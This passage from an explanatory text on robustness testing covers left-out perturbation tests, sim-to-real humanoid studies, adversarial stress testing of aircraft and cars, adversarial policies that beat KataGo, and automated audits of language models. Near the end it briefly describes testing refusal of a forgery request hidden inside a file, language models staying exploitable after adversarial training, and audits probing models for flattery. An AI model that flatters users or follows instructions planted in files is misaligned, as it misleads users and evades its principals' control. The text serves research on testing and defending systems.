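The tests described so far measure a system on families that the tester chose. To imitate a change that nobody chose, researchers can leave a family out on purpose:

1. Choose several perturbation families and set at least one aside.
2. Train a system against the others, or pick whichever of several systems does best on them.
3. Test that system on the family set aside.
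4. Compare it with a system that did not go through step 2 but performs about as well in normal conditions.

A developer might train the cart-pushing robot to handle changes in friction and mass, then test it with a smear on the camera lens. If that training also helped the robot cope with the smear, that would be some evidence that a system that passes one kind of test is more likely to pass another.

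The weakness of this design is that someone also had to think of the left-out family and be able to simulate or build it. It therefore probably resembles the other families more than a real surprise would, which makes the results too favourable. Researchers can also bias the result the other way by leaving out a family they expect to defeat a rival method. The family counts as left out only for the first test, because a developer who sees the result, changes the system and tests again has started to train on it.

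### Why simulator settings cover only some disturbances

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* to test TOCABI, a walking robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. They first worked out what domain randomization can and can't prepare a robot for.

A simulator calculates how the robot's joints move from an equation of the form

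M × a + C + G + F = T

Here a is the acceleration of the joints, M their inertia, C the effect of their speeds, G gravity, F the contact with the ground and T the torque (turning force) from the motors. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Changing the simulator's settings changes the terms. Each becomes its normal value plus a deviation, such as M + ΔM, and the motors deliver T + ΔT.
2. Moving all the deviations to the right-hand side gives M × a + C + G + F = T + D, where D = ΔT − ΔM × a − ΔC − ΔG − ΔF.
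3. So a robot with altered settings moves exactly as the normal robot would if an extra torque D acted on its joints.
4. Each choice of settings produces one rule for how D depends on the robot's state. Randomizing the settings produces a set of such rules, and the simulator's formulas fix their form.
5. Training therefore covers the difference between simulator and reality only if the D of the real robot belongs to that set.

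To see how restrictive this is, suppose the simulator can change only the inertia and damping of a single joint. Then D is always a constant times the acceleration plus a constant times the speed. A spring that pulls the joint back to its resting angle adds a torque proportional to the angle instead. If the joint swings at one steady frequency, the acceleration is also proportional to the angle, so the spring has the same effect as lowering the inertia. But matching the spring at a second frequency takes a different inertia, so no single setting matches both. A real simulator has more settings, but still a limited number. Some can't be changed during training, such as the softness of the ground in many simulators, and some effects, such as certain kinds of gear friction, may not be in the formulas at all.

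The derivation by Cha and colleagues shows which disturbances the policy practised on, but a policy may cope with others. They therefore overstate the result when they conclude that a policy can move successfully from simulation to a real robot only if the real D is in the set. All three methods they compared worked on the real robot in the laboratory, although no simulator matches a real robot exactly.

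### Random networks against random settings

They instead generate D directly. At the start of each simulated walk, which lasts at most 20 seconds, the simulator gives a small neural network new random weights. The network takes the robot's state as input at every step and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton-metres on each joint, plus a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. Nobody trains this network, and its output doesn't correspond to any particular physical fault. Half of the simulated robots receive these disturbances.

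The researchers compared this with ordinary domain randomization, which varied friction, mass, damping and other settings, and with a method that adds random forces unrelated to the robot's state. All three methods also varied the delay in the robot's commands.

| Test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the usual ranges of settings | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
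| Success with the ranges widened | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with normal joints (0.8 m/s requested) | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Speed with joint damping and friction at the top of their ranges | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Speed with a spring added to each joint | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Policies still walking after a minute on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
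| Real robot on a gym mat | All fell | Mixed | All succeeded |

The first row may be the most informative. In that test, the domain-randomization policy was tested on the settings it had trained on. The random-network policy had never trained with changed friction or mass, so nearly everything in the test was of a kind new to it. It failed in 6 of 2,048 runs, while the domain-randomization policy failed in 120.

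Widening the ranges added 96 failures for domain randomization and 27 for the random networks. The paper is unclear about how far the ranges widened. It describes a 10% expansion and calls friction of 0.7 to 1.3 times normal well outside the training range, but that range was 0.6 to 1.4. An appendix lists friction of 0.4 to 1.85 for the same test. The fall from 94.1% to 89.5% may therefore result from a shift considerably larger than 10%.

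None of the methods had included joint springs in training. With the springs added, two of the three policies trained with domain randomization collapsed and the third made no progress. But these policies reached only about half the requested speed even with normal joints. Cha and colleagues had also trained them in one simulator and run this test in another, so the springs were not the only change from training. The springs pull each joint towards its starting angle, whereas "joint elasticity" usually means flexing between motor and limb.

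Random networks did better here but still lost more than half their speed. Their limit of 50 newton-metres may help explain the loss. At the stiffness used in the test, a spring reaches that torque once the joint has turned about 11 degrees, and a walking robot bends its knees further.

On the real robot, the mat was 6 cm thick. The robot also had different feet, each 3 kg heavier, and carried extra batteries. Because these changes were combined, the falls can't be attributed to the softness of the mat alone. Each method had three policies, trained from different random starting points (*seeds*). If three of the six policies were going to fall regardless of method, the chance that they would be exactly the three trained with domain randomization would be one in twenty. That is suggestive, but it comes from one robot, and the researchers who proposed the new method also chose the tests.

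The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. Cha and colleagues tried narrower and wider ranges for domain randomization and kept the ones that gave the most accurate walking in normal conditions. They note that wider ranges generally make a policy more robust to new conditions, but they do not report testing the wider version on the springs or the mat.

The broad disturbances did better in all of these tests, but they are harder to turn into a safety claim. A developer can measure a warehouse floor's friction and check whether it lies within the trained range, but nobody can inspect a worn gearbox and tell whether it lies within the range of a random network. The networks' only memory is the robot's previous action, so they can only roughly imitate a fault that depends on how the joint has moved over time. They also never alter what the robot senses.

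### Training on moved cameras

Cui and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, because their benchmark includes two versions of one vision-language-action model. The team behind LIBERO-Plus, an earlier robustness benchmark, had given OpenVLA-OFT extra training on its own perturbations, which include changes to the main camera, the lighting and the background. The result, OFT-Plus, has the same architecture and almost the same success rate in normal conditions. These are the averages over the five severity levels:

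| Hardware change | Alters a camera image directly? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Main camera moved | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Main camera twisted | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Main camera's field of view | Yes | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Wrist camera shifted | Yes | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Robot's base moved | Yes | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Table height | Yes | 80.3% | 78.5% |
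| Gripper pads | Only close up | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Control rate | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Strength of commands | No | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Noise in reported hand position | No | 96.4% | 96.8% |

OFT-Plus gains an average of 13.7 percentage points on the three changes to the main camera, but the two models never differ by more than two points on the other eight changes. A developer who tested only the main camera would conclude that OFT-Plus is much more robust overall, which is wrong for eight of the eleven changes.

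Cui and colleagues emphasise that visual training didn't help with faults the cameras can't see, but the table shows that it also did almost nothing for three faults they can see. The most telling of these is a shifted wrist camera. The extra training never moved that camera, and OFT-Plus handles the shift no better than the original model does. The model seems to have learned to cope with new views from one particular camera, which is a much narrower ability than "visual robustness".

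The extra training at least did no harm elsewhere, though such training can. In a small pilot, Cui and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The retrained model coped well with camera changes on two groups of short tasks, but it did no better on faults that leave the image unchanged, and its success on long tasks in normal conditions fell to 69%. A second version, trained on more long tasks, brought that figure back up to 85% but lost most of the improvement on camera changes. Averaged over all the faults in the pilot, both versions kept a smaller share of their normal success than the original model did.

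### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers ran experiments of this kind on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, years before the robot studies. Many use *adversarial examples*, images altered just enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *adversarial training*, the developer generates such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This works for one type of alteration at a time, which raises the question of whether it also helps against other types.

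Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested five types of alteration at several strengths. One type, called elastic, warps a picture slightly. Training classifiers against strong warping made them better at handling it and worse at handling the other four types.

The team then proposed a standard score in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The *unforeseen attack robustness*, or UAR, of a classifier against one type of attack is

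UAR = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six strengths) ÷ (sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieves at the same strengths)

If a classifier's six accuracies add up to 210 and those of classifiers trained for that attack add up to 375, its UAR is 56. As OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains, a score near 100 means the classifier does about as well as one whose makers knew the attack in advance. The score uses six strengths because the result at a single strength can be misleading. A classifier trained on another attack looked well defended when tested with mild warping, but it wasn't well defended against stronger warping.

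The next table shows results for classifiers that Kang and colleagues trained against a common attack, which limits how far each pixel's value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column gives the average UAR over six attacks left out of training, including artificial fog and snow.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on normal images | UAR, trained attack | Average UAR, six other attacks |
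|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at scores on the attack used in training would choose the classifier in the fourth row, which does worse on the unseen attacks than the classifiers in the two rows above it. Past a certain point, classifiers that scored better on the training attack scored worse on the unseen ones.

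The same table also shows that some robustness carries over to the unseen attacks, since even the score in the last row is more than double that of an ordinary classifier. Training against a related attack, which limits the total change to the image, did better still, raising the average from 14.0 to 50.7. It helped against warping and snow, which look nothing like it, but not much against fog. Adding the first attack to that training took twice the computing power and raised the average only to 50.9. However, some of the six "unseen" attacks are fairly similar to the trained ones, so part of this transfer is less impressive than it sounds.

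### Photographs that nobody altered

Even when an artificial perturbation such as computer-generated fog is left out of training, a researcher has still chosen it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by using new photographs as the left-out condition. One of their test sets, ImageNetV2, came from a team that had tried to repeat the procedure used to build ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers were still less accurate on the new photographs than on the original ones. Because the team had been trying to avoid a difference, ImageNetV2 comes closer to an unplanned shift than any artificial perturbation does.

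Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers. Classifiers that are more accurate on the old photographs are also more accurate on the new ones, so comparing accuracy on the new photographs alone would mostly show which classifier is better in general. The researchers therefore fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old, using only classifiers with no special training for robustness. A classifier's *effective robustness* is its actual accuracy on the new photographs minus its predicted accuracy. If its predicted accuracy is 70% and its actual accuracy is 72%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

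They then checked whether effective robustness to artificial changes predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For blur, noise and similar corruptions the correlation was 0.24, so robustness to them accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted better than the average. But training on altered brightness gave classifiers little effective robustness on new collections of photographs, so a corruption's higher correlation did not mean that training on it would help much.

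There were exceptions. Adversarially trained classifiers had positive effective robustness on neighbouring frames of a video, which differ by tiny amounts, as adversarial examples do. They were usually no more accurate on those frames than ordinary classifiers, though, because the training had reduced their overall accuracy. A method that distorts training images in elaborate ways gained 11.2 points on a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects. Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs helped most consistently, but at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one classifier trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing.

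### Choosing corruptions that predict better

If artificial corruptions predict poorly on average, a better selection might help. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions by how much training on one helped with another. For blur and noise, for example, they trained one classifier on each, then divided the improvement against noise from blur training by the improvement against noise from noise training. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the two fractions. A score of one means training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and zero means neither helps with the other.

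The researchers grouped corruptions with similar patterns of scores, which produced six groups. They then checked the grouping on 21 other classifiers. The average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 within a group and 0.10 across groups.

Drawing corruptions from more of the groups also improved prediction. When six corruptions came from two groups, a classifier's loss of accuracy on them had an average correlation of 0.67 with its loss on five sets of natural images. When the six came from six groups, the correlation was 0.72. Tests with corruptions drawn unevenly from the groups predicted less well. These gains are small, but they required no additional corruptions.

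Correlations of about 0.7 seem to conflict with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. The gap is wider on ImageNetV2, where two existing sets of corruptions reached 0.86 and 0.92 in the later study by Laugros and colleagues. The likely reason is that the later study used the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what a classifier's general quality predicts. Its classifiers ranged from a small standard network to very large ones trained on extra data, and the better ones probably lose less accuracy under almost any change. The higher figures are therefore useful for choosing between classifiers of very different quality, but the lower one is more relevant to whether robustness training has worked.

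Later work found ways to improve robustness to unseen attacks but did not explain when that robustness would appear. Another paper called *Position*, from 2024 and about adversarial examples, reports that *regularization* greatly improves robustness to unseen attacks that are too faint for people to notice. Regularization here discourages a classifier from changing its answer sharply when the image changes slightly. Making it stronger also lowers accuracy on normal images. The paper adds that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defence will work against, and that most research had dealt with faint changes, not visible ones such as altered lighting.

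The classifiers in these studies are small and old by current standards, and developers now train on far more varied data, which helped most in 2020. The exact figures are therefore a poor guide to current systems. But the OFT-Plus comparison suggests that robustness training is still narrow.

### Equally good systems that fail differently

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different systems, because the process starts from random numbers. All these experiments, however, treat a training method as if it produced one system. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on ordinary test data. This is a problem when those systems behave differently on other kinds of data.

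Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of b − 1/d, where b is how fast the disease spreads and d is how long people stay infectious. If the data show growth of 0.2 a day, b = 0.3 with d = 10 days fits them exactly as well as b = 0.7 with d = 2 days. In the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of people infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%. More data from the early weeks can't show which pair is right, and the pair a program finds depends on where it starts searching.

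The same pattern appears in real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The predictors performed about equally well on people from the mostly British group that supplied the training data. Their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds, and the correlation between their rankings in the two groups was only 0.135. The researchers also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies' accuracies on normal photographs clustered around 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points, but their performance on changed images differed substantially.

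With random forces, some of the humanoid's three policies crossed the mat and others fell or veered off, although all three came from the same training method. A company could have tested a policy that passed, then sold a robot running a policy from a second training run that makes it fall. Left-out tests should therefore cover several seeds if the claim is about a training method, and the exact system on sale if the claim is about a product.

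Testing several seeds also helps explain a failure. If every seed fails in the same way, the training data or method probably lacks something the task needs. If only some fail, the method can produce a robust system, but the ordinary tests don't identify it. The developer can then use a further stress test to choose between the seeds, although the kind of perturbation in that test no longer counts as left out.

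### Leaving out kinds of prompt

A language model developer could run the same experiment by training a model to refuse many rewordings of the forgery request, with and without irrelevant sentences, and then testing it with the request inside a file. The developer would compare this model with a copy given the same amount of extra training on something unrelated, since any further training may change how readily a model refuses.

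A family of perturbations is harder to leave out of a language model's training than out of a robot policy's. Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of text, which includes typos, paraphrases and files with instructions in them. A developer can keep a family out of the last stage of training, but can rarely show that it was absent from the earlier text. Success on the left-out family might come from that earlier training, which is why the comparison with an otherwise similar model matters so much.

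Some evidence from language models agrees with the image results. Taori and colleagues cite earlier work that compared artificial changes to single words with naturally occurring ones, and found that robustness to one carried over only partly to the other. More recently, the models in Africa and Mani's study of consistency training complied slightly more often with ordinary harmful requests after the training. As with strong warping of images, training on one kind of input was followed by worse behaviour on another, though consistency itself may not have been the cause.

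### When robustness carries over

The results make more sense if we ask whether what a system has learned to do would help with the new change. A policy trained with random networks has learned to keep its balance when its joints receive torques it didn't command. A spring, a heavier foot and a soft floor all produce such torques, so the skill helps with each of them. OFT-Plus has learned to find objects from unfamiliar positions of the main camera, which doesn't help when the wrist camera moves, even though both changes involve moving a camera.

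Labels are some guide to which perturbations belong together. Laugros and colleagues formed six groups from measurements alone, and most of the groups have an obvious name, such as blurs or changes in lighting. But one label can cover different faults, as when noise in a robot's position reading turned out to be two faults depending on whether it reached the controller. The same method can also work best on faults with different labels. In *RobustRLlib*, a method designed for corrupted observations was also the best against corrupted commands.

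Explanations like these are easy to invent after seeing the results. They become evidence when someone writes down beforehand which left-out families should benefit and which shouldn't. If the account of the humanoid is right, the random-network policy should also cope better with a cable dragging on one leg, but should have no particular advantage when its tilt sensor gives false readings. If it did equally well on both, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

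A developer can't make such a prediction about a change that nobody has thought of, because the mechanism is unknown as well. They can still spread the tests over as many mechanisms as possible and avoid counting related tests as independent. If the 40 corruptions were independent random draws, passing all of them would limit the share of shifts that break the system to about 7%. If they amount to only six independent draws, one for each group, the limit is 39%. The true limit is probably between these figures, since corruptions in the same group are related but not identical. Neither figure is a guarantee, because people chose the corruptions by hand.

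## Adversarial search for failures

The stress tests described so far mostly fix their conditions before the system runs. An adversarial search chooses each new condition based on how the system handled earlier ones, which can make rare failures much easier to find. But the search favors conditions likely to cause failures, so it takes extra work to infer from them how the system would behave in ordinary use.

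### What a search saves

Suppose a robot fails in one run in 100,000. A tester who draws conditions at random needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A grid of five settings with ten levels each has 100,000 combinations, and if the robot fails in only one of them, the tester may still have to run nearly all of them to find it.

A guided search can do much better if runs that nearly fail look different from runs that succeed easily. Suppose each of the five settings has one bad level, the robot falls only when all five are at their bad levels, and it leans a little further for each setting at its bad level. The tester can try all ten levels of the first setting, keep the one that produces the most lean, and then do the same for each of the other settings. This finds the fall in at most 50 runs.

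However, measuring lean doesn't help if the robot stands perfectly upright in 99,999 combinations and falls in the remaining one. A guided search needs the continuity assumption too, because lean can guide it to a failure only if the robot leans more in nearby combinations.

The savings matter most when conditions can change during a run. If a nearby driver can do one of two things each second, a 50-second drive has more than 10^15 possible versions, which is too many for any grid to cover.

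### Turning guided runs back into a failure rate

The share of guided runs that fail is not a failure rate, because the search visits dangerous conditions far more often than a user would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failed run x a weight:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum, over failed runs, of P(x)/q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, P(x) is the probability of a run's conditions x in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the test.

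Suppose one warehouse run in 1,000 takes place on a slippery floor, and the robot falls in 1% of those runs and in no others. Its true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. A tester makes half of 10,000 runs slippery and sees about 50 falls. To correct for the extra slippery runs, the tester weights each fall by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. With slippery floors at their usual frequency, seeing 50 falls would have taken about five million runs.

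This works only if the tester knows P. If one floor in 100 is actually slippery, the estimate is ten times too low, and further runs won't reveal the mistake. The choice of model can matter a good deal in driving simulations. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians that produced fewer collisions than the default ones in CARLA, a driving simulator, under the same conditions.

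The test also has to give every condition that can cause a failure some chance of occurring. If the simulator never produces lens smears, the estimated failure rate won't include the failures they cause.

Even with a correct P, the weights can vary so much that the estimate is useless. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose a tester raises the chance that the car ahead brakes suddenly from 1% to 10% in each of 50 seconds. A crash with no sudden braking then counts as much as about 160,000 crashes with five sudden brakings, so one rare crash can change the estimate greatly. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that this variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex traffic.

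### Near misses between aircraft

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search works like this:

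1. Draw a starting position for two aircraft from a statistical model of real radar data, and keep it fixed.
2. In each simulated second, choose how the pilots turn, climb and change speed. The search does this by setting the simulator's random number generator, so it can replay any flight exactly.
3. Add the logarithm of each choice's probability to the flight's score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so likelier flights score higher.
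4. At the end, add a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided. If they didn't, subtract the distance between them at their closest point.
5. Start again, return more often to choices that led to high scores, and finally report the best flight found.

In the last step, the search picks the choice with the highest value of

average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is how often the search has reached this point in the flight, n is how often it has tried this choice from there, and c is a constant. The second term is large for neglected choices, which keeps the search from settling too early on one idea.

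Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated flights from each of 100 starting positions and found a near collision from 18 of those positions. In a separate comparison that gave their search and random sampling the same computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often aircraft nearly collide. In large simulations of a later prototype, aircraft nearly collided in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. At that rate, 200,000 flights from fresh random starts would include about 35 near collisions. Random sampling may therefore compare better with the search when it can vary the starting position, although the two sets of simulations used different versions of the system and may differ in other ways.

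For the other 82 starts, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no near collision was possible or the search had missed it.

Many of the failures required unusual behaviour from pilots. In some, a pilot first flew the opposite way to the instruction. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the one it was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases extremely unlikely. They also thought the model that guided the search overestimated the probability of the sudden manoeuvres, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

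A search with three aircraft was more useful, finding near collisions from 25 of 100 starts. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb. They then followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for flights in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. They found such flights from 10 of 2,700 starts. When they searched for flights in which only TCAS failed, they found them from 22 starts. This comparison is more informative than the 18% figure because both systems faced the same kind of search with the same budget, and because the large random simulations also favored ACAS X.

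### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles an hour. The search controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The score penalised departures from expected behaviour, which the researchers took to be continuing to walk at a steady pace.

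They compared the tree-building search from the aircraft study with a neural network that learns which disturbances to choose:

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 800,000 | Car |
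| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The neural network needed less than 1% as many steps as the tree search in the first and third scenarios, but 43% as many in the second. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1%, without mentioning this exception. Their figures for the tree search are the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to allow for repeating the search until the result is reliable. A single run of the tree search in the second scenario took only about 18,500 steps to find a collision.

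The last column matters more for safety. In two of the three scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into its path, which tells the car's designer nothing about what to fix. In the remaining one, the pedestrian simply walked across. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it reacted too late, and the remedy is to make it look beyond the kerb. (The researchers used a simple driving program that they knew to be unsafe.)

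The search returned so many unhelpful collisions because it counted any collision as a failure. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions that the car is responsible for, which requires a formal definition of blame.

Researchers have since extended adaptive stress testing to flight management systems and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). The same review notes that such methods give no performance guarantees, because they may not cover every scenario.

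### Measuring a crash rate in hostile traffic

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance weights to do both:

1. Estimate from recordings of real traffic how likely drivers are to make each manoeuvre in each situation.
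2. Let the simulated cars around the test car follow those probabilities nearly all the time.
3. At moments when a crash could soon happen, let a neural network raise the chance that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in.
4. If the test car crashes, multiply the ratios P/q from every step to get that crash's weight.

At most steps the surrounding cars behave normally, so the ratio is exactly one and the weights vary much less. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, showed that a few hostile changes to normal traffic could reduce the test miles needed without biasing the estimate.

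The newer study trained the neural network only on the critical moments, which in one comparison meant discarding 99.3% of the recorded steps. A network trained on all the steps failed to increase the crash rate because the uninformative steps far outnumbered the informative ones.

The table shows how many test runs it takes to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic |
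|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones.

In the first test, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in hostile traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes were therefore about 20,000 times as common, but the number of runs needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100. The reduction was smaller because the hostile runs have unequal weights, so the test needs more crashes to reach the required precision. At those crash rates, it needs about 290, compared with about 30 for the ordinary test.

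Feng and colleagues checked the weighted crash rate against 234 million simulated runs in ordinary traffic, and the two agreed. This is a good check of the overall rate, but at the ordinary crash rate those runs would contain only about 37 crashes, so it can confirm the overall rate only to within about a third. It is weaker evidence about any single type of crash. The test-track results have no such check, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million runs.

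A search that gets better at causing crashes can get worse at measuring how often they happen. In one version of the training process, crashes became steadily more frequent during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

The study varied only the road's shape and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. It did not vary the weather, for example, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by snow. It covers in-range and combined shifts in other drivers' behaviour very well, but a snowstorm is an outside-family shift.

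Testers can also pick cases from recordings of real driving. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose a set of cases that represents ordinary driving and includes high-risk situations. Such cases are realistic because they come from real driving, but like any log of past use, they leave out situations that were never recorded.

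### Searching for a robot policy's weak points

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used search to train vision-language-action models. It first tested existing models on 17 hand-chosen perturbations of the robot's commands, camera images, surroundings and instructions. Errors in the commands did the most damage. Noise equal to 2.5% of the largest allowed value cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% noise cut it to zero.

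They then ran two searches during training. One was for the small error in the commands that would do the most harm. Trying every error on a robot would take far too long, so the search maximised the model's training error instead. In a pilot study, training error had a correlation of −0.95 with the success rate, which makes it a good substitute, at least for the command errors in the pilot.

The other search chose which perturbation to train on next. It used a rule like the one in the aircraft study, favouring perturbations that had done the most harm but also returning to those it had rarely tried.

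In simulation, this training raised the average success rate across the 17 perturbations by 12.6 percentage points over the baselines. On a real robot arm with four kinds of perturbation, the trained model beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had learned from 25 demonstrations and by 30 points with 100.

These searches make it easier to find the worst member of a known family of perturbations, but people still chose the families. One search looks only at errors in commands, and the other only selects from a list. A wider search might deform the object a robot has to grasp, or look for wordings of an instruction that make it do the wrong thing. The tester would then have to check that the object still resembled something in a real warehouse and that the instruction still described the same job.

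Guo and colleagues' trials on the real arm show that the training helped outside the simulator. But the trials compared success rates, which doesn't establish whether a particular failure found in simulation would recur on the hardware. Testing that would require replaying each simulated failure on a real robot and counting how many recur.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In the driving and robot studies, a critic can always blame the simulator for a failure. The board game Go doesn't have this problem, because the board is the program's entire environment and any legal position can occur. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player.

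In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo and had a new program play against it, starting with older and weaker versions. The new program learned only from its own moves, and when it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

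Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and searched again. The second opponent used a different strategy, getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of KataGo's computing power. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time.

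The opponent plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. Human experts can also copy its strategy to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's results against strong players didn't reveal this weakness, since strong players don't normally play that way. The first search didn't reveal it either, because it had found an easier way to win.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions with rings to its training. Tseng and colleagues also trained a version over nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a program with a different type of neural network, called a vision transformer. The last column gives results with the defended program examining 65,536 positions per move:

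| Defence | Games lost to the original ring attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (at 512 positions per move) | 78% |

Nearly all the successful new attacks still used a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. A person would put all these rings in one perturbation family, but training on some of them gave the programs little protection against the next. One new attack of a different kind led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then exploited a rule against repeating positions.

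The defences helped somewhat by increasing the resources an attack required. A new opponent beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when that version examined 4,096.

Defending against any *fixed* attack, one that doesn't change in response to the defence, turned out to be easier than defending against *adaptive* attacks, in which the attacker searches again after the defence is in place. Language models, too, have remained exploitable after extensive training against attacks, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

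### Automated audits of language models

Petri and Bloom, two tools from 2025, use language models to test other language models. With Petri, a model improvises adversarial conversations with the model under test and looks for worrying behaviour. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, such as flattery, analyses what it would involve, and writes varied scenarios that might bring it out. A tester can then run and score these scenarios.

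In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories. They used both tools to build the test and wrote some scenarios by hand from documented incidents. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios.

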